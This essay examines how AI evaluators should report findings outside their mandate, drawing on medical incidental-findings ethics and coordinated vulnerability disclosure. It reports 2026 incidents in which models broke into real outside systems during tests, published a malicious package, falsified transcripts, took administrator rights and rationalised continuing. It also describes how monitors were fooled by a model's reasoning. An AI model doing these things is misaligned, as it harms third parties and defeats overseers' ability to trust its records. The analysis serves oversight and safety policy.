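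The two theories differ over whether they cover what a professional notices in passing. Richardson considers a researcher who walks a participant down the hall to the scanner and sees what looks like a melanoma on the person's neck. He does not count this as an incidental finding, because walking down a hall is not a study procedure. But the plumber has to mention the termites, even though they are not part of the plumbing. An AI evaluator who hears in passing that nobody reads a developer's monitoring alerts is in the plumber's position. Privileged access is the better model for such cases, because it covers what an evaluator learns outside the test.

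It also clearly supports telling the developer, which gave the evaluator access and would usually want to know. Neither theory shows that an evaluator owes anything to people outside its relationship with the developer.

### Whether to go looking

A duty to report what one happens to see does not have to include a duty to search. Richardson and Belsky think brain imaging researchers should generally have participants' scans read for signs of disease. Miller and colleagues, Wolf and colleagues, and the Presidential Commission disagree. Many brain imaging researchers are psychologists with no training in diagnosis, the scans are not set up to show disease clearly, and searching takes money away from research. Wolf and colleagues make an exception for a researcher who is also the participant's doctor.

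Under this position, participants may take silence to mean that they are healthy, and consent forms do not remove that risk. *SHIP-MR and Radiology*, a paper on a whole-body scanning study, reports that participants expect to hear about anything that affects their health even after confirming in writing that they will not. The public could easily make the same mistake about an AI model. If an evaluator tests only hacking ability and publishes no alarming results, readers may conclude that the model is safe in general. The evaluator can reduce this risk by listing the dangers it did not look for.

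In clinical genetics, by contrast, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) published a list in March 2013 of 24 conditions, with the genes and variants behind them, that laboratories should search for whenever they sequenced a large part of a patient's genome for any clinical purpose. They were to report what they found in patients of any age, according to ADLM's *Regulatory Profiles*. ACMG called these results incidental findings, but in the Presidential Commission's terms they are secondary findings, because the laboratory looks for them on purpose.

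The first version of ACMG's recommendations told laboratories to search for and report findings regardless of the patient's wishes, which conflicted with an established principle in genetics that people may choose not to know. The Presidential Commission wanted clinicians to respect that choice as far as their duty to the patient allowed, and stressed that professional guidelines do not replace a doctor's judgment. ACMG later let patients opt out. *Incidental Findings in Study Participants* reports that by 2022 ACMG's list covered 78 genes linked to conditions that doctors can do something about, that the recommendations are addressed only to clinicians, and that ACMG describes them as "completely voluntary". (The first version's figure of 24 counted conditions rather than genes, so comparing it with 78 does not show how much the list grew.) *Taking it to the bank* (Graham, Hallowell and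 colleagues, 2021) reports that searches based on such lists find something in roughly 3% of people.

AI evaluators could adopt a similar list of a few things to check for in every test, such as contact with real systems, use of credentials the model wasn't given, and attempts to game the scoring. Each item would have to be serious, reasonably easy to recognize, and open to some remedy. If the list were published, the developer would know before signing what the evaluator would look for, and much that now falls outside the mandate would fall within it. Evaluators would also be less tempted to avoid awkward discoveries. The Presidential Commission warns clinicians against deliberately avoiding results to escape responsibility for them, and an evaluator that wants to be hired again has a similar motive to avoid findings.

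Developers have a much weaker claim than patients to opt out of hearing about unexpected findings. A patient who refuses to hear about a cancer gene mainly puts themselves at risk, but a developer that refuses to hear about its model's attacks on outsiders leaves those outsiders at risk. ACMG's original rule, which had testers search for and report findings regardless of what the patient wanted, is therefore easier to defend for AI than it was for genetics.

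### What looking costs

In the studies that Wolf and colleagues collected, between 13% and 84% of brain scans showed an incidental finding. For CT colonography, a scan of the bowel that also covers most of the torso, the range was 15% to 89%. The rates vary because the studies scanned different populations, used different methods, and used different definitions of an incidental finding.

Far fewer of these findings are urgent. At most 1.2% of people in the brain studies needed immediate referral to a doctor, while between 1.8% and 43% had a finding that called for a routine appointment. In the bowel studies, about 10% of participants had a finding elsewhere in the body that might be medically important and needed follow-up. These figures count suspected problems and do not show how many people turned out to be seriously ill or benefited from knowing. *Biobanking and risk assessment* says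 that evidence on benefits and harms is limited in research using stored samples and data, and that it is often hard to tell whether a finding will help the person at all.

Estimates of the cost of following up an unexpected finding depend on what they include. Wolf and colleagues put the cost of extra diagnostic scans after CT colonography at $24 to $34 per person, averaged over everyone in the study. The Presidential Commission cites an estimate of $1,322 for each disclosure from a biobank, a store of samples that many research teams share. That figure includes retesting the sample, tracing the person and providing genetic counseling. Neither figure includes the worry, or the harm from an operation that proves unnecessary.

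In a survey described in *Evolution of universal review and disclosure of MRI reports to research participants*, 87% of participants preferred to receive every finding from their scans, whether or not it mattered medically. The people who do the scanning are divided. A manager interviewed for *Ethical framework for the detection, management and communication of incidental findings* had seen about 3,000 people scanned each year for twelve years and did not believe that incidental findings were saving lives. A neuroradiologist in the same interviews called them a big problem. Age probably explains part of the disagreement, since centers like the manager's often scan healthy students, while large population studies include older people.

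False alarms are common in this work largely because serious disease is rare among people who feel well. Suppose 10 people in a group of 1,000 have a dangerous condition, and a reviewer spots nine of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the healthy people. The reviewer will flag 108 people, of whom 99 have nothing seriously wrong. False alarms can make up an even larger share of the flags when AI tests look for rare events. If an automated search of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review had caught all six intrusions but wrongly flagged one in every thousand clean runs, it would also have raised about 141 false alarms.

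Radiologists have agreed on which unexpected findings they can ignore. For CT colonography, they grade findings outside the bowel on a five-step scale. They must report findings in the top grade to the referring physician. Findings in a lower grade are probably unimportant but may deserve a further look, and those below that need no follow-up. AI evaluators would benefit from agreeing on a similar scale with the developer before the test. Otherwise, they will have to argue about how serious a finding is when the developer has the most reason to play it down.

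Medical authorities also judge each kind of scan separately. A US government panel recommended yearly lung scans for certain patients despite the potential harm from incidental findings. According to the Presidential Commission, the agency that runs the Medicare insurance program declined to pay for CT colonography, partly because nobody knew whether its incidental findings did more good than harm. Likewise, showing that a search was worthwhile in one kind of AI test would be weak evidence that it is worthwhile in another.

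### When the people at risk have not consented

In medical research, the rules can leave much to the participant's wishes because the same person usually agrees to the test, carries the risk and receives the news. In an AI evaluation, the developer agrees to the test and receives the news, but strangers carry much of the risk. An evaluator could therefore follow the medical rules by telling only the developer, and the people in danger might never find out.

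In *Spaulding v. Zimmerman*, decided in Minnesota in 1962, an insurance company had hired a physician to examine a man who was claiming compensation for injuries from a car accident. The physician saw signs of an aneurysm in the man's aorta, the main artery from the heart, and told the company but not the man. Miller and colleagues think the physician should have told him too, although the company was the client. An AI evaluator is in a similar position because the party that pays is not the party in danger. But on their account, the physician had a duty to the man because he had examined him in person with his consent. The company that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked had no dealings with Irregular and had not agreed to anything.

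Research on stored data is closer to AI evaluation. A scientist who uses scans from a biobank never meets the people scanned and often can't find out who they are. Graham and colleagues examined the usual arguments for a duty to disclose and concluded that they don't apply to such scientists, who lack the relationship with those people that would support the duty. The biobank may have a duty to disclose, depending on its relationship with the people who gave their data. If they are right, an AI evaluator's professional duties are mainly to the developer, and the developer's duties to its customers and others are a separate matter.

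The ordinary duty to rescue can still cover strangers, because it doesn't depend on a relationship. It is strongest when an AI agent is inside a particular company's systems, since the evaluator may know whom to call. When the finding is a dangerous capability, there is no particular victim to call, and a member of the public could do little with the news. The developer is therefore the natural one to tell first, though the evaluator may have a duty to warn third parties if the developer does nothing.

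The duty to rescue also depends on how much the rescuer must sacrifice. Scanlon's principle requires only a slight or moderate sacrifice, and an evaluator that breaks a confidentiality agreement may face a lawsuit and lose access to every future model. A small nonprofit could reasonably say that this is more than moderate. But the developer and the evaluator determine the size of that sacrifice when they write the contract. If they agree that the evaluator may warn people in immediate danger, it can do so with little sacrifice and no longer has its strongest reason for staying silent.

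Genetics offers a partial model for handling findings that endanger people other than the client. A gene variant found in one person may put relatives at risk, and *Biobanking and risk assessment* observes that the person may then feel obliged to tell them. Researchers can often rely on this, since most people would not want a brother or sister to die of something preventable. An AI developer with a launch date and a share price to protect has commercial reasons to delay, so an evaluator has less reason to trust that the developer will warn the people at risk.

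Disclosure can also create danger in AI, which it rarely does in medicine. Telling Sarah Hilgenberg about the malformation in her brain could not make it worse, but publicity about a dangerous model can attract misuse. A medical researcher weighs the benefits and harms of telling one person, while an AI evaluator may have to give several audiences different amounts of detail. The developer might get the full record, a government biosecurity team enough to judge the threat, and the public only the fact that a serious problem exists.

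## Searching test records and confirming what was found

An evaluator has to notice that something happened and work out what it was before deciding whom to tell. The evidence is usually in a transcript, which records the instructions a model received, its written reasoning, the commands it ran and the replies it got. Transcripts can be very long. The runs in which Claude models broke into outside systems took roughly 10 to 34 hours each, according to Anthropic, and the one in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package contains almost 1,900 actions.

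### How evaluators notice something unexpected

Live monitoring is the only method that can stop an incident while it is happening. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor, built after the summer's incidents, that detects when a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a monitor must be set up with the limits of the test. When Anthropic ran the hacking filters from its public products over three of the incident transcripts, they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each, including many from before the model had reached the internet. Anthropic now asks its outside evaluators to specify in their monitors what each test allows, so that the monitors raise an alarm when the model leaves the test, not whenever it hacks.

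Most other discoveries come from reading transcripts afterward. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of printed pages long. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warns that reading every transcript by hand can take prohibitively long, while spot checks may miss rare behavior. Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. Its first search that month found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs. A random 1% sample would have had about a 94% chance of missing all six.

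Evaluators can search every transcript for keywords, but a model may do the thing they are looking for without using the expected words. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes a model that scored surprisingly badly on a hacking test. Reading a few transcripts showed that it had sometimes refused to take part, in language that a keyword search could not reliably catch. Evaluators therefore increasingly have another AI model read the transcripts. CAISI built such a tool, ran it on test records it had already collected for other purposes, and found several examples of cheating.

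Warnings can also come from outside, as when Hugging Face found an intruder or Irregular warned OpenAI. An evaluator that relies on them will learn only of harm that someone else has noticed and traced back to the test.

### Whether evaluators have a duty to search

Most of the medical authorities discussed earlier reject a duty to search research scans for disease, partly because many researchers cannot read the scans and the search takes money from the research. Those reasons are weaker for AI evaluators. An evaluator who specializes in hacking is qualified to recognize a break-in, and has to look at the transcripts anyway to check the test result, since a high score may come from cheating and a low one from refusals. For this reason, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends systematically analyzing an agent's inputs, actions and outputs.

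Unlike a brain scan, which does not cause the tumor, an evaluator that runs a hacking agent may be the source of the danger, and the people harmed may have no other way to learn where it came from. This is a stronger reason to search test records than any in the medical debate.

The main argument against such a duty is the money and time it would take. METR used about $400,000 worth of free model access to study some 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, and its three investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises. An evaluator with a week's access to a model could not look for every possible danger on that scale. It could still do a short published list of checks, like the one suggested earlier, on every run rather than a sample, and keep the records so that someone can search them for other things later.

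### Anthropic's two searches

In July, Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, so it relied on AI agents to search the runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. This search left out a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident, which came to light in August. Nothing in the July results revealed the gap, and reading the original 141,006 runs more carefully would not have uncovered the incident.

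Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

That is reassuring about break-ins, but rediscovering four incidents is a weak test of the method because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. We also learn little from the search about dangers that don't involve contact with the internet, such as expert advice on growing a virus.

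The second search also shows why a flag is poor evidence by itself. The four incidents involved seven runs. If each run counts as one transcript, about one flagged transcript in 1.3 million contained a serious incident. The share of flags that are real depends on three numbers:

share of flags that are real = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the proportion of transcripts that contain a real incident, s is the proportion of real incidents that the reviewer flags, and f is the proportion of harmless transcripts that it flags.

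Anthropic's account gives no error rates for its search, so the ones used here are invented. Suppose that 10 of the 9.2 million transcripts contain a real incident, and that a reviewer catches 90% of real incidents and wrongly flags one harmless transcript in 10,000. The reviewer would flag nine real incidents and about 920 harmless transcripts, so only about 1% of its flags would be real. If each flag took half an hour to check, checking them all would take one person about 12 weeks.

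Now suppose that a second reviewer checks the 929 flags, again catches 90% of the real incidents, and wrongly passes one false alarm in 100. About eight real incidents and nine false alarms will remain, so nearly half the flags will be real, but the two reviews together will have missed two of the ten incidents. These figures hold only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If they make the same mistakes, the second review will remove few false alarms.

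When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it had an AI model search all its transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to what other agents were doing. The search returned ten hits, but only three to six were genuine.

### How far to trust AI reviewers

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) warns that its authors had to leave much of the reading to "often-unreliable AI agents". These agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One of them left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and no one noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that other errors remain.

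The AI reviewers also tended to side with the agent they were reading about. One agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description. The AI reviewer's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second AI reviewer to look again, it suggested that the first reviewer had been too harsh, because other agents had approved the submission.

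Anthropic found a similar weakness in one of its own monitors, which reads transcripts after the event. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the package incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But in the incident involving Anthropic's unreleased research model, the monitor caught the problem only because the model had written about the harm it was doing. Reviewers should therefore read each transcript both with and without the reasoning.

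METR also could not rule out that its AI reviewers had lied. It was using GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate an attack in which that model accounted for about 5% of the agents. METR noticed no lies, but was not confident that it would have noticed them. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had already found that AI agents were much weaker at tasks that require strategic judgment or modeling an adversary, skills that help in spotting deception.

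Even so, METR thinks it could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI help. It makes sense for AI reviewers to find passages and for people to decide what those passages show. CAISI worked this way, with people validating each instance of successful cheating it reported. People also make mistakes. At Anthropic, human reviewers dismissed some warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

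Percentages produced by AI reviewers need particular care because they depend on how the question is worded. METR found that at least 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, but earlier estimates using looser criteria were around 50%. Anthropic trusts comparisons more, such as how often a model misbehaves before and after a change to its instructions, because a reviewer that is too strict or too lenient will affect both figures.

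### Confirming a finding

The first step in confirming a finding is to copy the records to a place the model cannot reach. In the Hugging Face case, agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined. The falsifications it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could have missed subtler ones. Automatic restarts had also erased parts of many transcripts. By the time OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it, so METR could not rule out that they had altered messages.

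The evaluator should also check that the records are complete, ideally against a separate source. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one, but often could not. OpenAI repeated this test on a larger scale, estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the agents' activity, and then supplied a much fuller set. When METR repeated its test with 100 messages, it found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more. METR learned that agents had succeeded in falsifying transcripts only once it had this fuller set.

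A second reader should then examine the original transcript before seeing the first reader's conclusion. If the first reader was an AI model, the second should be a person or at least a different model.

Repeating the run shows whether the behavior was a fluke. A hacking test that reached real systems cannot safely be repeated unchanged, so Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the old transcripts and had another Claude model simulate the replies from the outside world. The simulated replies may be unrealistic, though, and a model that starts in the middle of an attack may continue only because the attack is already under way.

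Repeating a test also requires access to the model. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI shut down and locked away the research model behind about 95% of the agents, and METR could not question it. Locking away a dangerous model is reasonable, but the developer should keep a secure way for investigators to run it.

Next, the evaluator has to check whether the task was broken or rested on a false premise. The benchmark in the Hugging Face case, ExploitGym, asks agents to break into programs through a specified flaw, and its creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be attacked that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. In Anthropic's fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to quit, but a fault in Anthropic's testing software prevented it. It tried to quit seven more times during the run. Anthropic's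 research model also lost its target, because the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. When Anthropic replayed that moment with an added instruction on how to quit without penalty, the model quit within four turns every time.

The finding is still valid if the task was broken, because the break-ins were real and models will meet impossible tasks in ordinary use too. But the evaluator can claim only that the model attacked outsiders when it could neither finish nor quit. That is narrower than claiming that the model attacks outsiders in general, and it suggests a different fix. Anthropic now tells outside evaluators to confirm that a task is solvable before they run it.

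### Separating what a model did from what it believed

On 30 July, Anthropic called its first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a test.) It based this on the models' written reasoning, in which they treated the real internet as part of the exercise much of the time. In September it published a different assessment, which found that the models had also been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, favoring evidence that let them continue. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

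The evidence against Mythos 5 came from experiments in which Anthropic took the replies the model had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of it. The copies judged that 79% of the replies came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognize such evidence but did not do so during the task.

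Anthropic then replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged about 88% of the time that its target might be real, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. If a mistaken belief had been the whole explanation, weakening that belief should have made the model more cautious. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route.

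Opus 4.7 had made a different mistake. It had correctly identified the company it attacked as real, but treated the attack as authorized. In replays, further proof that the company was real barely changed its behavior. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate at which Opus 4.7 touched the system from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Training the model to recognize the real internet would therefore have done little good.

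Anthropic also used interpretability tools, which try to translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, one tool picked up a signal that they were real. This evidence is weak because the tool's output is sometimes made up, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

In July, Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism" partly because its newest model, the research model, had stopped when it realized its target was a real company. The replays undermined this observation too. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

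The September assessment is based on much better evidence than the July one, but it is not conclusive. It relied heavily on AI graders whose work Anthropic could not fully check, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the results meant. METR has an agreement to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff. Outside review is useful here because a developer would rather blame a faulty test than the model it sells, while an evaluator whose test was badly sealed would rather focus on the model.

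### What a first notice should claim

Most of Anthropic's errors in July were in its interpretation, which it could have left out without delaying the notice. Taking longer did not prevent every factual error either. In the September assessment, Anthropic first wrote that the malicious package had stayed online for about 90 minutes and that the research model had broken into several neighboring systems. On 10 September, it corrected the time to less than an hour and the number of systems to one, close to what it had written in July.

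Some facts take longer to confirm. In July, Anthropic reported that 15 real systems had run the package. It later concluded that all 15 probably belonged to security companies that install new packages in sealed environments to check them. The count was right, but readers could easily have assumed that 15 ordinary businesses had infected computers. Evaluators can include such a number in a first notice if they add that nobody yet knows who owns the systems.

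A good first notice would therefore cover:

- what the model did, when, and to what kind of system
- which version of the model was involved, and which safeguards were off
- whether the activity has stopped
- which records the evaluator has searched, how it chose them, and which it has not searched
- what it does not yet know, including why the model acted as it did

The fourth item would have helped in July. Anthropic gave the number of runs it had reviewed, but readers could not tell how it had decided which tests might have had internet access, the step at which the search failed. Anthropic did better on the fifth item in its interim post of 31 August. It named two likely failures in the models, acknowledged that the test's design had contributed, and listed questions it had not answered, such as whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that their surroundings were real.

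The same list works for a dangerous capability, with a note on whether a specialist has checked the result yet.

An outside evaluator can often establish from its own records what a model did, but it can seldom find out why. Replaying a test requires the same version of the model, and interpretability work requires access to the model's internals, and the developer controls both. The evaluator's first notice should therefore ask the developer to preserve the model and all related records, before a routine update or deletion makes it impossible to explain the model's behavior.

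## How security testers report problems outside their assignment

Security testers have worked out rules for who should receive the first notice of a problem and when the recipient should answer by. In a penetration test, a company pays outsiders to attack its computers and report the weak points, and the testers sometimes find things they weren't asked to look for. Other researchers examine software without a contract and follow separate rules for reporting flaws to its makers.

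### What penetration testers agree before they start

Rules of engagement are the written terms that tell a security tester what to touch, when to stop and whom to call. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes a template. The leader of the test team and the client's senior managers both sign it. It gives the testers permission to do things that the client's policies normally forbid, and it settles these points:

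- The client lists the systems that the testers may attack, by network address, and those that are off limits, such as a payroll database. If another company hosts some of the client's systems, that company usually has to consent in writing.
- The two sides decide what should halt the test, who may restart it and how.
- Each side names its contacts, and the client supplies an emergency call list that the testers can read at a glance.
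- The client learns which machines the test will come from, so that its staff can tell the test from a real attack.

NIST also wants testers to log every command with its time and target. If something breaks during the test, the log shows whether they caused it.

Several of the 2026 incidents would have broken these rules at the first step, because the companies the models attacked had not consented. If the evaluator lists permitted targets by network address, the software running the test can block everything else, and the model doesn't have to work out which companies are real. An evaluator that gives its agents internet access could publish the addresses of its test machines, so that anyone the agents attacked would know whom to call. The test would be somewhat less realistic if the model could look up those addresses.

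A human tester who is unsure whether a system is in scope can ask the client, and NIST expects them to. An AI agent needs a similar way to stop and ask a person.

### When the tester finds something else

If testers find signs of a real intruder, NIST advises them to tell the named contact immediately and stop testing the affected systems while the client responds. Testing of other systems can often continue. Testers who gain administrator rights on a critical system should also tell the client immediately instead of waiting for the final report. AISI took six days to tell OpenAI about its incident, which fell short of this standard.

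Testers may also pick up data that belongs to neither them nor the client. NIST leaves the handling of such data to the client's legal department. HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programs for other companies, is stricter with people testing its own platform. If they come across user data, they must report it immediately and stop.

NIST says the plan should identify in advance any requirement to report evidence of a crime to the police. This works well if the criminal is an outsider, but if the evidence implicates the client's own managers, the emergency contact may be involved. A tester can prepare for this by asking for a second contact outside management, such as a board member. An AI evaluator could use a similar contact if it learned that a developer's staff were hiding bad test results.

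In each of these cases the tester tells the client, and the client decides whom else to tell. That is reasonable when the client owns the systems at risk. But an AI developer often doesn't own them, as the attacks on outside companies showed, so an evaluator's rules of engagement also need to specify who will contact the owner of an outside system and how soon.

### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

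Researchers who find a flaw in a product they were not hired to test usually follow coordinated disclosure. They first tell the party able to fix the problem, and publish later by agreement or at a deadline. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University acts as a go-between for researchers and vendors, the companies that make the software. The process has five steps:

1. Report. The researcher sends the vendor a description of the flaw, either directly or through CERT/CC.
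2. Acknowledgment. The vendor confirms that it has the report. If it doesn't reply, CERT/CC tries to warn other companies that build on the product, sends the vendor a reminder and then publishes, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*.
3. Triage. The vendor checks whether the flaw is real and how serious it is.
4. Fix. The vendor writes and tests a patch. Project Zero (2019), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, often suggests one.
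5. Publication. The researcher or CERT/CC describes the flaw publicly, and users install the patch. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows the vendor to add a statement, even one that disputes CERT/CC's assessment.

In November 2026, Silvanovich (2026) announced new disclosure deadlines for Project Zero in *Policy and Disclosure*, and three days later Anthropic changed its own in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Anthropic's deadlines cover flaws that it finds in other organizations' software, not dangers that evaluators find in its models.

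| Policy | Time from report to publication | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, with or without a patch | Usually shorter for flaws under attack or especially serious threats; longer if the fix means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system |
| Google Project Zero, according to Silvanovich | 90 days, with or without a patch; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | A separate Google policy for flaws under attack; rare extensions |
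| Anthropic | 90 days; from 1 January 2027, 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for others | Seven days for flaws under attack; a negotiated date for flaws that vendors cannot fix quickly |

### Why researchers set deadlines

For more than a decade, Google's researchers set no deadlines and let vendors choose when to publish. Many fixes took over six months, and vendors never fixed some flaws, according to Project Zero. Project Zero later gave vendors 90 days, and by July 2025 they had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws before the deadline. It gives no matching percentage for the earlier years, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the deadline. One vendor did respond 40% faster over seven years of reports about the same product.

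A deadline also limits how long users remain exposed to a flaw that someone else may already have found. This matters more now because a flaw that one AI model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Anthropic no longer expects a flaw to stay private for 90 days. CERT/CC adds that without an orderly way to publish, frustrated researchers tend to publish on their own to force the vendor to act.

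The drawback of a deadline is that some flaws become public before a patch exists. Project Zero used to argue that this did little harm, since few attackers could turn one of its reports into a working attack. AI has weakened that argument too. Silvanovich now thinks it reasonable to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as its patch appears. Publishing an unpatched flaw may therefore hurt users more than it used to, even though secrecy also protects them less. Project Zero is shortening its deadline in stages to give vendors time to speed up. When it consulted vendors, they also worried that their staff might fix flaws with a deadline ahead of more serious ones without one, and that companies unable to meet a very short deadline might stop trying.

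Security testers do not always enforce their own disclosure deadlines. When Anthropic announced its new policy, it had already let some high- and critical-severity flaws pass its 90-day limit without publishing them. It gave the software's maintainers another 30 days.

Researchers disagree about who should learn of a flaw before it is published. Project Zero has generally refused to give affected organizations early details, because in its experience sharing them led to leaks and slower patches. OpenAI prefers some early sharing when a flaw reaches many products at once. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's proposal, which grew out of a two-month effort to fix flaws in the web programming language PHP. An organization would be told early if it protects others, needs time to act and can keep a secret, and it would receive only the details it needs for its job.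 The software's maintainers would make the final decision.

Even a vague early warning can now help attackers find a flaw. In 2025 Project Zero began announcing, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product it was in, because it believed this information was of little use to attackers. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a way to exploit a flaw when the programmer knew only "roughly what it was about". An AI evaluator considering a public hint, such as naming the field in which a model has shown a dangerous ability, should assume that some readers will use AI agents to investigate it.

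### Reports that a bug bounty does not cover

Bug bounty programs pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Each program covers only certain systems. A report about any other system usually earns nothing, and the researcher sometimes loses legal protection as well. GitHub lists the web domains its program covers and excludes all its other domains from both rewards and its promise not to take legal action. It also cannot give permission to test another company's systems. A researcher who follows a flaw from a listed domain to an unlisted one may therefore be worse off for reporting what they find there, even if it is the more serious problem.

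AI companies' programs for reporting flaws tend to exclude the findings that matter most to AI evaluators. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no way to report a flaw and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Conventional security failures were in scope 91% of the time, compared with 45% for harmful output and 27% for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. But most publicly recorded AI incidents concerned harmful content.

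OpenAI (2026) went further than most when it opened a Safety Bug Bounty for some dangers that are not security flaws. The program still excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI runs occasional private programs for particular harms, such as help with biological weapons. For anything else, OpenAI may pay case by case if the flaw leads directly to user harm and the researcher can point to "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This condition helps the company get reports it can act on, but a model's general skill at planning a biological attack has no discrete remedy, so the most serious kind of finding is among the least likely to qualify. According to SecurityWeek, rewards go up to $7,500, at OpenAI's discretion.

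Companies have good reasons to limit which reports they pay for. Jailbreaks are plentiful, and many only make a model swear or repeat what a search engine would show, so paying for all of them would bury the important reports. But a researcher who finds something serious outside those limits has to spend time writing it up without pay, and may have to admit to testing without permission. Keeping quiet is easier, and posting the finding on social media at least earns some attention. Nobody has measured how many reports are lost this way, and people who report for the public good may not need to be paid.

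Developers usually pay contract evaluators for the engagement, not for each finding, so an out-of-mandate finding takes up time they need for the agreed work. Developers could prevent much of this loss by setting aside a day or two of paid time for unexpected findings and extending evaluators' access if they need longer.

### Three proposals for reporting AI flaws

*Position* (Longpre, Klyman and 32 colleagues, 2025) makes three proposals for bringing the practices of software security to AI. Longpre and Appel also summarize them in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

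Evaluators would follow agreed rules of engagement and use a standard flaw report that lists the system, the time, the flaw, how to reproduce it and which policy it violates. Since a model may give a different answer each time, the report should also include how often the bad output appears.

Second, developers would run disclosure programs that cover safety problems as well as security flaws, and promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. Researchers could report anonymously and stay in touch while the developer worked on the problem. Many companies offer only an email address for reports.

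Third, a Disclosure Coordination Center would handle flaws that several developers share. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often defeats another's, but researchers may tell only one company. The center would pass each report to the developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies concerned, and later to the public. It would also set the delay before publication and deal with requests for more time. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) supports the idea and adds that recipients could subscribe to tags. Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged with one of its models.

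By late 2026 the first proposal had made the most progress. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations and built *FLARE-AI*, an open-source reporting form. The 12 existing systems they compared had forms with 7 to 53 fields, and only three allowed anonymous reports. FLARE-AI has six required fields, accepts every kind of flaw or incident, and can send one report to several developers and databases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop it, but that does not commit them to act on the reports they receive. The paper offers an early demonstration version and does not show that reports sent through it have led to faster fixes.

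Developers have adopted the second proposal unevenly. OpenAI's safety program is a step toward it, but its scope is much narrower than proposed, and in 2025 more than a third of AI vendors had no reporting channel.

Only parts of the third proposal exist. CERT/CC accepts reports about any company's AI system, and FLARE-AI can do some of the routing. In September 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA launched its own platform for coordinating disclosures, replacing the one CERT/CC had hosted (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). CISA intends the new platform for flaws that could receive a number in the standard public catalog of software vulnerabilities, so it has no obvious place for a report about a model's skill in virology.

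The events of July 2026 show how a center could help. Irregular could pass Anthropic's warning to OpenAI only because it happened to test both companies' models. An evaluator with one client would not have known whom else to warn, and might not have been free to tell them.

### How a dangerous capability differs from a software flaw

Coordinated disclosure relies on the vendor being able to fix the flaw. A patch replaces faulty code and protects each user who installs it from that flaw. Piao and colleagues call it an open question whether AI models can be "patched" at all. A dangerous capability is often not an ordinary fault, because the knowledge that lets a model help a vaccine researcher may also let it help an attacker.

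None of the developer's remedies fixes the problem as cleanly as a software patch. Retraining may damage useful abilities or fail to remove the dangerous one. Filtering the model or offering it only to vetted customers is faster but leaves the ability in place. Withdrawing the model fails if the developer has published the weights (the numbers that make the model work), because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running it.

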